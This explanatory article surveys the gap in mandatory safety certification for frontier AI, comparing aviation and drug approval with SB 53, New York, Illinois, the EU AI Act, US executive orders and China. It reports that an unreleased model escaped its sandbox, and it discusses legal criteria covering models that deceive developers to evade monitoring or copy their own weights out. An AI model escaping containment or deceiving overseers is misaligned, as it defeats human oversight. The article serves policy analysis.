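# Releasing frontier AI without mandatory safety certification: the governance gap and proposals to close it

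## What safety certification is and why AI models are released without it

In the United States, a new type of airliner cannot carry passengers and a new drug cannot go on sale until a federal agency has found that it meets a safety standard. Most countries have no such rule for frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. As of December 2026, the company that built a model normally decides when it is safe enough to release. Safety certification is a formal finding, by a body other than the developer, that a model meets a set safety standard.

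Aviation certification has three stages. Under the U.S. Code, the head of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues a type certificate for a design after finding that the aircraft is properly built, performs properly and meets minimum standards. The agency may run any tests it considers necessary for safety or require the manufacturer to run them. Making copies of the design requires a production certificate, and each aircraft then needs an airworthiness certificate. According to the FAA's *Airworthiness Certification of Aircraft*, the agency can revoke that certificate if the aircraft stops matching its approved design or is no longer fit to fly. For medicines, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees, the U.S. Code's *New drugs* section bars anyone from putting a new drug into interstate commerce without an approved application, which must contain full reports of the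 studies on whether the drug is safe and whether it works. Both systems have let dangerous products through, but both require the maker to convince a regulator before the first sale.

### From training to release

A developer creates a frontier model by training a neural network on a very large amount of text, code and other data. During training, a program adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, until the network predicts the next fragment of text well. Further training turns it into an assistant that follows instructions, or an agent that carries out tasks on a computer. The developer chooses the data, the size of the training run and when it starts, and in most places needs no one's permission.

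OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides what follows into research, internal deployment and external deployment. During research, the company keeps the model in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. In internal deployment, staff use the model, for instance to write code or do AI research, while the company tests and monitors its behaviour. External deployment is the model's release, often to customers through a website or programming interface. If the model is open-weight, anyone can download the weights and run or alter them, and no one can recall them afterwards.

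Before release, the developer runs dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether the model could help cause severe harm, such as a biological attack or a cyberattack. Most large developers publish a safety framework, a policy that explains which capabilities they test for and what safeguards a bad result triggers. In OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, severe harm includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident to which a model materially contributed. OpenAI sets in advance the scores that would suggest a new level of danger. It treats a single round of tests as a lower bound on the model's abilities, since users may later draw out abilities that the testers missed, and it adds evidence from outside experts and from people who try to make the model misbehave. It then makes what it calls a "holistic judgment" on whether the model has crossed a threshold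 and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, without needing anyone outside the company to agree.

A developer's own employees and directors decide whether to release a model. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and safeguards and, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, recommends to the leadership whether the model is safe enough to deploy. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, the leadership can reject that advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives outsiders a somewhat larger role, though external reviewers cannot veto a release. Since April 2026, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects members of the company's board, has been able to request an external review of the company's risk reports and has had to approve the reviewers.

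Companies sometimes pause development voluntarily. In August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI had paused frontier training efforts after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox. OpenAI made that decision itself and could reverse it on its own. The US government now has some role too. By June 2026 the Trump administration had issued an executive order on frontier AI, and the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that the order's evaluation process may have created an "FDA for AI" in practice, though not formally.

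### Disclosure, evaluation, audit, certification and approval

Proposals for closing the gap differ mainly in what they would require a developer to do before release, and the terms for these requirements are easy to confuse. Suppose a company has trained a model called Larch that is unusually good at finding flaws in software, and wants to sell it next month.

A disclosure rule would require the company to publish or report facts about Larch, such as which tests it ran, what the results were, and how it guards the weights against theft. A pure disclosure rule would still let the company sell Larch immediately after reporting that the model can break into hospital networks.

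An evaluation is a measurement. For example, testers might give Larch a replica of a well-defended network and record how far it gets. The testers may work for the company, a contractor, or the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department body that tests frontier models. The score does not determine how much hacking ability is too much.

In a third-party audit, an independent organisation examines Larch or the company's safety practices. Its staff read the test logs, question employees and perhaps rerun some evaluations, then report whether the company kept the commitments in its safety framework. If the framework is lax, an honest auditor can report full compliance even though Larch is dangerous.

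Certification requires a fixed standard and a body willing to state formally that Larch meets it. The standard might require, for example, that skilled testers working for two weeks fail to get Larch to attack a power grid. The federal aviation rules in the eCFR, the online text of US regulations, define an airworthiness approval as a document certifying that an aircraft conforms to its approved design and is in a condition for safe operation. Safe operation is a suitable aim for Larch too, but the conformity requirement can't be applied because nobody has an approved design for a language model.

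Under prior approval, also called licensing or preclearance, Larch stays off the market until an authority permits its release. A certificate can also exist without such a rule, as a voluntary seal that customers look for. Carpenter (2024), in *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, uses "approval regulation" to mean a regime in which a product must go through a minimum of experiments and the government grants or refuses a licence based wholly or partly on the results. He warns that this regime would fit frontier AI badly if it were simply copied.

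*Certified Safe* proposes a certification process modelled on the FAA's type certificate. The process would start before Larch existed. A company planning a training run above a set size would first need a training authorisation, covering the details of the model, a timetable, estimates of how its abilities would grow, and verification of agreed safety and security measures. Work on the basis for certification would take place during training, under monitoring.

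A milder design gives the government a veto. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposes that qualified third parties test every model above a certain size for cyber risk, biological weapons, loss of control (an AI system acting against its operators' intentions when they cannot reliably stop or correct it) and the automation of research that could speed up those dangers. Officials could then block a model that presented unacceptable risks. If they did nothing, Larch would presumably be released, whereas a prior approval system would hold it back until they acted. If the agency were short of staff, this difference could matter more than the wording of the standard.

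### Compute and capability thresholds

Few people want to put every chatbot through this, so most proposals are capability-calibrated, meaning that the demands rise with what a model can do or with a proxy for it. The most common proxy is a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a rule applies. Regulators count computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. The total is roughly six times the number of weights times the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. If Larch has one trillion weights and the company trained it on 20 trillion tokens, that gives 6 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, just over the threshold of 10²⁶ that recurs in American proposals. Compute thresholds are practical because the company can calculate the figure before training starts and cannot easily dispute it. But compute is an imperfect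 proxy for capability, because better data or algorithms can produce an equally able model with less of it, and connecting Larch to new tools after release can make it more capable without changing the count.

A capability threshold is a level of measured dangerous ability above which a rule or safeguard applies. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two such levels. At High, the company holds back release until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. At Critical, it also requires safeguards during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model. For cybersecurity, Critical includes a model that can use tools to find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, disclosed preliminary evidence that Astra, then unreleased, might have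 reached that level. METR, a research organisation that evaluates models, found capability thresholds in the policies of nine developers in its survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Anthropic's policy originally included a promise to pause if the safeguards were not ready, but the company substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts. A capability threshold targets the danger more directly than a FLOP count does, but it depends on the quality of the tests, and the developer has to build the model before anyone can test it.

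### From a white paper to a vetoed bill

In July 2023, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) set out much of the vocabulary that people still use. Its 24 authors came from universities, think tanks, law and AI developers including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They argued that rules written for particular uses, such as policing or power stations, are a poor fit for frontier models. Dangerous abilities can appear without warning and testers can miss them, safeguards on a deployed model are hard to make reliable, and models can spread beyond their intended users. For example, Meta meant the weights of its language model LLaMA only for researchers who applied, but within a week users had posted them on several websites.

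They proposed three building blocks. The first was standards, which experts, companies and civil society would write together and which could later become law. The second was visibility for regulators, who would learn what developers are doing through reporting duties, audits and whistleblower protection. The third was compliance, with options ranging from voluntary certification to an authority with the power to fine, or a licence for releasing a frontier model and perhaps for training one. They thought a licence for release alone might not be enough, since thieves can steal a model before release and the developer's own staff may already be using it.

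They were, however, cautious about licensing. They would reserve it for activities where the evidence pointed to large-scale harm and weaker tools looked inadequate, and they thought that requiring it for the models of 2023 could burden developers more than the risk justified. They also conceded that nobody yet had a robust, comprehensive set of tests to put a standard into practice.

The federal government started with reporting requirements. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued on 30 October 2023, required companies training models with more than 10²⁶ operations to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected the model weights, and the results of their safety tests. The order gave no official the power to refuse a release. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

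California's legislature tried to go further. SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, would have applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety protocol before training and keep the ability to shut the model down. Before release, they would have had to submit a statement that they had taken reasonable care to prevent critical harms, such as a cyberattack on infrastructure causing mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. From 2026, they would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year. This was still not certification in the FAA's sense, because the developer would have written the statement and no agency would have had to find the model safe before it went on sale.

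The final version of the bill passed the Assembly by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9. Critics called its language vague and predicted that it would entrench the biggest companies, though OpenAI, one of the biggest, also opposed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered models based on their size, regardless of whether they were used in high-risk settings. He also said it would give the public a false sense of security by leaving out smaller models that might be just as dangerous, which, taken at face value, is an argument for a broader law.

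Models are released without certification partly for political reasons, but also because many of the people most worried about the risks for some time asked for no more than disclosure. Amodei says that in 2023 and 2024 nobody could yet tell what form the dangers would take or how best to test for them, so a binding law ran a high risk of requiring pointless paperwork and missing the real hazards. Anthropic therefore backed transparency laws, including those that California, New York and Illinois went on to pass. This is a flattering account of his own company's lobbying, but in 2023 Anderljung and colleagues had made much the same complaint about the state of testing.

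OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) continues. OpenAI hopes this documentation will develop into safety cases, which are full, evidence-based arguments about risk like those used in other dangerous industries. It acknowledges that making them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power would be hard.

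In 2026 the developers said they would accept more regulation than before. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) describes OpenAI's earlier plan, which was to turn the state laws into a national law that overrides them, strengthen CAISI and prepare society for attacks. By September the company was asking Congress for mandatory rules that would require models to pass evaluations before deployment, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*. Days later Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described a draft bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws. Senators were still negotiating it as of 14 September 2026.

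There are roughly four positions on what to do now. Supporters of mandatory certification, such as the centre-left think tank Third Way in *Check Before Launch*, want an independent assessment of whether a model is safe before anyone may release it. Others want the industry to pay for a standards body that writes the tests and checks models against them. Opponents of approval, including the Cato Institute, expect vetting to lead to regulatory capture, politicisation and legal uncertainty. Opponents usually propose disclosure and liability for harm instead. A fourth group thinks developers should slow or stop building more capable models, because a check at release comes too late.

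## What the law requires before a frontier model is released

Frontier AI has been regulated in China since August 2023, in the European Union since August 2025, and in the United States since January 2026, when California's SB 53 took effect. Large developers now have to write safety policies, publish summaries of their risk assessments and report serious accidents, and regulators can fine those that don't. But almost no jurisdiction requires anyone outside the company to agree that a model is safe before it goes on sale.

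### California's SB 53

After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom convened a group of experts to propose an alternative. They published their final report in June 2025, and SB 53 incorporated its recommendations. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called SB 53 much narrower than SB 1047 and "very light-touch", with transparency as its main tool. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025.

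The act, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets two thresholds. A frontier model is a general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original run. Larch, the imaginary model whose training took 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, would qualify even if the original run had taken only 0.9 × 10²⁶ and reinforcement learning the rest. The act places heavier duties on a "large frontier developer", a company whose revenue, combined with its affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

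Suppose first that Larch's maker is a start-up with $40 million in revenue. It must publish a transparency report when it releases Larch, but the report need only contain basic information: the company's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any restrictions on them. The start-up must also report critical safety incidents and must not mislead anyone about catastrophic risk. These duties carry no fine for a company of this size, because the penalty clause covers only large frontier developers.

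A company with $2 billion in revenue must also use its report to summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outside evaluators took part. The report is due "before, or concurrently with" deployment, so the company may publish it when it opens Larch to customers, without anyone outside the company having read it first.

A large developer's main duty is to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company defines dangerous capability thresholds, what safeguards it applies, how it protects unreleased weights, and how it reviews risks before it deploys a model or uses it extensively inside the company. The act lets the company decide what it will do on each subject. For example, the framework must describe how the company "approaches" the use of third parties to assess risk. On a plain reading, a company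 that hardly used them could comply by saying so.

Once the company has published its framework, breaking it is a violation of the law, unlike breaking the earlier voluntary policies. Only the Attorney General can sue, and may seek up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. The company can also change the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. If Larch turned out to be so good at hacking that the framework ruled out its release, the company could loosen the framework, release Larch the next day and explain the change three weeks later. However, its transparency report would have to summarise the bad test result, which would deter some companies more than the fine.

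The act covers only some dangers. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The oversight condition seems to exclude an attack on a hospital network in which a criminal closely directs Larch, although this is one of the likelier ways for someone to misuse the model.

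A developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If people are in imminent danger, it must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Most of the incidents the law lists involve death, injury or a catastrophe that has already happened. A sandbox escape like the one that led OpenAI to pause training in August would not qualify by itself. If nobody was hurt and the damage was small, it would count only if the model had deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring, the deception happened outside a test designed to provoke it, and it materially increased catastrophic risk.

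SB 53 does apply to models before release. A large developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. These summaries are confidential. The act also protects employees responsible for managing such risks if they report a specific and substantial danger to the public, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal channel for reporting.

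*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, explains the reasoning behind this design. If lawmakers act early, they may entrench bad rules, but waiting leaves people exposed. SB 53 therefore lets the companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own safeguards, and requires them to disclose evidence that officials can check and later lawmakers can use. This is a reasonable way to learn about a new technology. However, the law relies much more on trust than on verification, since no provision requires an outsider to test a model or audit a company. The report recommends that California strengthen its capacity for evaluation and argues that SB 53 should not be the final step.

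### New York and Illinois

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed an earlier, stronger version of its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which would have prohibited developers from deploying a frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The developer would still have been the first to judge its own model's risk, but releasing a model that was too dangerous could have been illegal even if the developer had completed all the required paperwork.

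Governor Kathy Hochul signed that bill in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to amend it. In her accompanying memorandum, she objected to broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as quoted in the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026, dropped the prohibition and brought the act close to California's. They also cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

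Much of the New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* matches SB 53 word for word, including both thresholds and the definition of catastrophic risk. The act is stricter about incidents, which developers must report within 72 hours, and it requires frameworks to describe "in detail" how a company handles each subject. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will administer the act and can write rules, including new reporting or publication requirements, without another vote in the legislature. Unlike SB 53, the act has no whistleblower protections.

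A large frontier developer must have a current disclosure statement on file and have paid its share of the office's costs to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. This requirement resembles a licence, but the statement covers only the company's names, addresses, major owners and contact people. It does not have to mention the model's abilities, and the act lists no safety grounds on which the office could refuse it. A company that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, on top of the assessments it owes.

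Of the three states with frontier AI laws, Illinois has gone furthest towards outside checking. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and Illinois lawmakers estimate that the three states account for roughly 40% of the US AI market (Dougherty, Capitol News Illinois, 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as sharing the same core template, so a company that sells one product nationwide has little reason to write three different frameworks.

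The duties in Illinois start in stages. From 1 January 2027, a large developer must have a disclosure statement much like the one New York requires, and renew it every year. A year later, it must also publish and follow a framework and undergo an annual audit by an independent third party. Fines match New York's, at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

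The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets fairly careful rules for audits. The auditor and the company may not have a financial interest in each other, and the company can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor must have people with technical expertise in frontier model safety and must see unredacted documents, though the company may require that the documents be read on its premises and not copied. The auditor then reports whether the company substantially complied with the act, explains any material deviations and assesses the company's internal controls. The company has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

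The lead auditor certifies "the results of the audit", not the model, and a weak framework can still pass. Audits happen once a year regardless of when models come out, so a company could release Larch in February and have its next audit in December. Still, from 2028 an independent auditor will have a legal right to see the evidence behind a large developer's claims, a right that nobody has under the California or New York acts.

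### What Washington has asked for

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, treats frontier models mainly as a cybersecurity problem. It requires agencies to develop a classified process for measuring how good a model is at cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Biological weapons and loss of control are not criteria for that decision.

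Rubin, Gass and colleagues (2026) of the law firm Latham & Watkins note that the order also told agencies to design a voluntary framework for developers by 1 August 2026. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before "other trusted partners" receive it, and the two sides can choose those partners together. The period ends when these selected outside organisations get the model, which may be well before the public does, though people often describe it as 30 days before release.

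The order does not specify what officials should do if they object to what they find. Section 3(c) adds that the section does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This disclaimer limits only what agencies can do under that section. Congress could still create a licensing requirement by statute, and the Senate draft of September would have let the federal government block unsafe models. A later president could also revoke the order, as Trump revoked Biden's.

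In late September the White House introduced the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed. The companies promised internal controls to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, outside assessment, and an independent board committee to review progress. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but the White House announced no way of enforcing it, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. As of 30 September, Trump still opposed federal legislation.

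The commitment had no deadlines until the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on some on 3 December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that no deadline applies to the auditors' actual work, so a company could keep the promise by signing a contract with an auditor on 31 December.

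State law could give these promises more force than the federal government did. Signatories don't have to include the promises in their California frameworks, but if one did, breaking them would violate SB 53 and the Attorney General could sue.

### The European Union

The EU's rules would clearly cover Larch. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and the Commission can also designate models below that threshold. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the EU threshold or learning that it will.

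Article 55 then gives the provider four duties. The provider must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which people try to make it misbehave. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, though providers of models already on the market then have until August 2027 to comply.

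The Act doesn't define how much risk is too much. In July 2025 the Commission published a Code of Practice, drafted by independent experts, that sets out a procedure for deciding. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign must show compliance another way. By August 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had signed, xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta had refused.

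A signatory to the Code must set its own criteria for acceptable risk in advance, and it may continue to develop, sell or use a model only if the model meets them. It must give the Commission's AI Office a report on the model by the time it goes on the market. It must also bring in qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the provider has searched and found none. The Code is stricter than California about near misses, because a signatory must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days even if nobody is hurt. Such breaches include a model copying its own weights to the outside.

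Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had powers that no American regulator has under the state laws or the executive order. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and require a provider to reduce a serious systemic risk. If necessary, it can restrict a model's sale, withdraw the model from the market or recall it. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with €10 billion in turnover could therefore be fined up to €300 million, compared with up to $1 million for a first violation in New York.

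The provider sends in its report and releases the model without waiting for an answer, so officials have to find a reason to intervene afterwards. That may work for a model that runs on the company's own servers, since the company can switch it off, but it works badly for an open-weight model because officials can't recall copies that people have downloaded.

The Act is unclear about models that stay inside the company. Most duties begin when a developer places a model on the market, and the Act exempts research, testing and development before that point. Its recitals also suggest that purely internal use may fall outside the Act if it isn't essential to a product and doesn't affect people's rights. But Article 55 covers risks from a model's development, and signatories to the Code are expected to assess risk throughout a model's life. A developer that had already sold one version of Larch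 would struggle to argue that none of these provisions applied to the next version, but one that had sold nothing might succeed.

### The United Kingdom and China

The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, a government body with a large technical staff, tests frontier models before release when developers let it, but it has no statutory power to demand access or delay a launch. In July 2024 the government said it would seek to legislate for developers of the most powerful models, but it had not published a bill by the end of 2025.

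China comes closest to requiring a check before release. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since 15 August 2023, apply to services for the public in mainland China. Under Article 17, a service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people must undergo a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. Officials have interpreted that category broadly enough to include ordinary chatbots. Although this is formally only a filing, the local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China reviews the provider's documents and tests the model before sending the case to the national office, and the provider waits for the result before launching. By the end of 2024, the agency had registered 302 services.

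A technical standard from early 2024 sets out the assessment. The provider must build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, draw at least 1,000 at random, and get acceptable answers to at least 90% of those. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse. The list of risks begins with content that threatens state power or violates "core socialist values", followed by discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and infringements of other people's rights.

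China has a fixed standard and an authority that can withhold permission, the two things Western frameworks most obviously lack, and it has put hundreds of services through the process. But a model could pass and still be very good at hacking into power grids, because the regulator mostly checks for other things. The Measures also exempt companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so they don't cover internal deployment or a service sold only abroad.

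### The gap in five parts

The table compares the rules as of early December 2026. The entry for the UK describes the position at the end of 2025.

| | Who sets the safety standard? | Who verifies? | Is a positive finding needed before release? | Who can block or withdraw a model? | Is internal deployment covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | The developer | Nobody has to; the Attorney General can sue | No | Nobody | Yes, by confidential summaries |
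| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | The developer | Nobody has to; the Attorney General can sue | No, only a statement of identity | Nobody | Yes, by confidential summaries |
| Illinois, SB 315 (audits from 2028) | The developer | An independent auditor, yearly, for compliance | No, only a statement of identity | Nobody | Yes, by confidential summaries |
| Executive Order 14409 | Nobody; the NSA decides which models count | Federal agencies, if the developer agrees | No | Nobody | Only if the developer offers access |
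| Joint Commitment | The developer | An auditor the developer hires | No | Nobody | Partly, by voluntary controls |
| EU AI Act and Code | The developer, within a set procedure | The developer, outside evaluators under the Code, and the Commission if it chooses | No | The Commission | Unclear |
| United Kingdom | Nobody | The AI Security Institute, if the developer agrees | No | Nobody | No |
| China | The state, mainly for content | The provider, then the Cyberspace Administration | Yes, for public services | The Cyberspace Administration | No |

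"Nobody" here means nobody under the rules in that row. Ordinary law still applies, and a court might stop a company on other grounds. OpenAI, for instance, already faces a class action over a hack of the AI platform Hugging Face, and Duball reports that the plaintiffs are relying on a computer-fraud statute. With that qualification, the governance gap has five parts:

1. Outside China, no public authority has fixed a level of danger at which a frontier model must stay off the market.
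2. No law outside China requires an independent body to examine the model itself before release. The EU's Code does, with exceptions, but only for companies that sign it.
3. Outside China, a developer can release a model without a positive finding from anyone else, and China's finding is mostly about content.
4. In the United States and the United Kingdom, no regulator has an express power under these rules to block or withdraw a model because it is dangerous.
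5. No government has to approve a model before its developer uses it internally. The three American states require some reporting about that use but set no limit on it.

Other countries seem to have similar weaknesses. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a World Internet Conference report by a group led by Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), assesses 24 countries using public information up to 31 August 2026. Most had fairly well-prepared institutions but were weaker in technical evaluation, verification and accountability. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for controlling deployment or for sharing reports of incidents and near misses. The group warns against treating the assessment as a ranking, and because it relies on public information, it will miss whatever governments do in private.

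Amodei's proposed veto would let officials block a model but would not require a finding that the model is safe. A certification law would require that finding, so someone would first have to set the standard for it. If either applied only at release, a company could still run Larch untested on its own servers for months.

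## The argument that the gap grows with capability

In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues thought that a licence could burden developers more than the risks from that year's models justified. People who want an outside check today needn't say that this judgement was wrong. They can argue that models have since improved faster than the safeguards and laws around them, so the missing check matters more each year. Safe AI for Humanity Foundation's *Mandatory Safety Thresholds for AI Deployment* (2026), a short working paper, states this conclusion outright but gives no measurements to support it. The argument needs at least five premises:

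1. The capability of frontier models rises quickly.
2. The worst harm a release can do rises with capability.
3. Verified safeguards, and the laws that could require them, improve more slowly.
4. Much of the harm would fall on people outside the company that decides on the release.
5. Some releases cannot be undone.

If all five claims hold, letting companies release models unchecked becomes more harmful as models improve. Only the claims about speed support the conclusion that the harm grows. Even if AI stopped improving, outsiders would bear the harm and some releases would be impossible to reverse. Those are reasons not to leave the decision to the company and not to wait for an accident before acting.

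### How fast capability is rising

The best-known measure of progress is METR's time horizon. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt software tasks and records how long their successful attempts take. It then runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time a human needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which the predicted chance is 50%. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. The horizon measures how long the tasks take people, and an agent that succeeds usually finishes several times faster.

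In a January update, METR (2026) estimated that the time horizon had doubled every 196.5 days over the whole record, and about every 131 days since 2023. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), repeated the calculation while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The trend is more reliable than any single model's score, because the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, while the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

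However, the amount of progress behind each doubling of the time horizon varies. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

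The measure is also nearing the upper limit of its reliable range. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research were still improving quickly and had become harder to measure.

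AI progress may be speeding up. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, and that AI's own contribution was probably the main reason the faster pace had lasted. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) gives the range of uncertainty as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

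Cotra, who works at METR but not on that assessment, estimates how much faster researchers must be working to double the overall pace of progress. Progress depends on computing power as well as new ideas, so if computing power grows at its old rate, ideas must arrive two to three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, the speed-up in labour has to be the square of the speed-up in ideas, or four to nine times. Allowing for ideas becoming harder to find, she estimates roughly ten times. The inputs to this model are mostly guesses, but its result is close to the speed-up of about twelve times that Anthropic's staff informally reported.

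The strongest evidence on the other side comes from inside the companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) extrapolates from benchmark scores to a frontier horizon of 26.7 hours on 1 September 2026, at an 80% success rate. OpenAI's central estimate for real work inside the company is about 12 minutes and Google's is about 9, so the projection is 133 times the first and 177 times the second. METR did not measure the 26.7 hours, but the difference is too large for a modest error to explain. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard the research group expects of its employees.

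METR acknowledges that its tasks are cleaner than most jobs, since each has a clear goal that a computer can score. This weakens forecasts about office work more than forecasts about hacking, because an attacker can often check automatically whether a break-in has worked. Writing attacks is therefore closer to METR's tasks than to Epoch's.

### What Claude Mythos Preview showed

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so that they could secure important software first. In tests, Anthropic found that the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser when a user directed it to.

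Finding a flaw and exploiting it are different skills, and an attacker needs both. In one of Anthropic's tests, models tried to attack open-source programs through roughly 7,000 entry points, with results graded on a five-tier severity scale. SecureWorld's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Autonomously Discovers, Exploits Zero-Days* reports that the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 reached the third tier once and never went higher. Mythos Preview reached the fifth, full control over what the program does next, on ten fully patched targets. Anthropic said it had not trained the model specifically to do this. The skill came from general improvements in reasoning about code and working independently, which also made the model better at fixing flaws.

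A company that set out to build a better programming assistant could end up with a model that is also better at hacking. A release law that applied only to models sold for security work would not cover that model.

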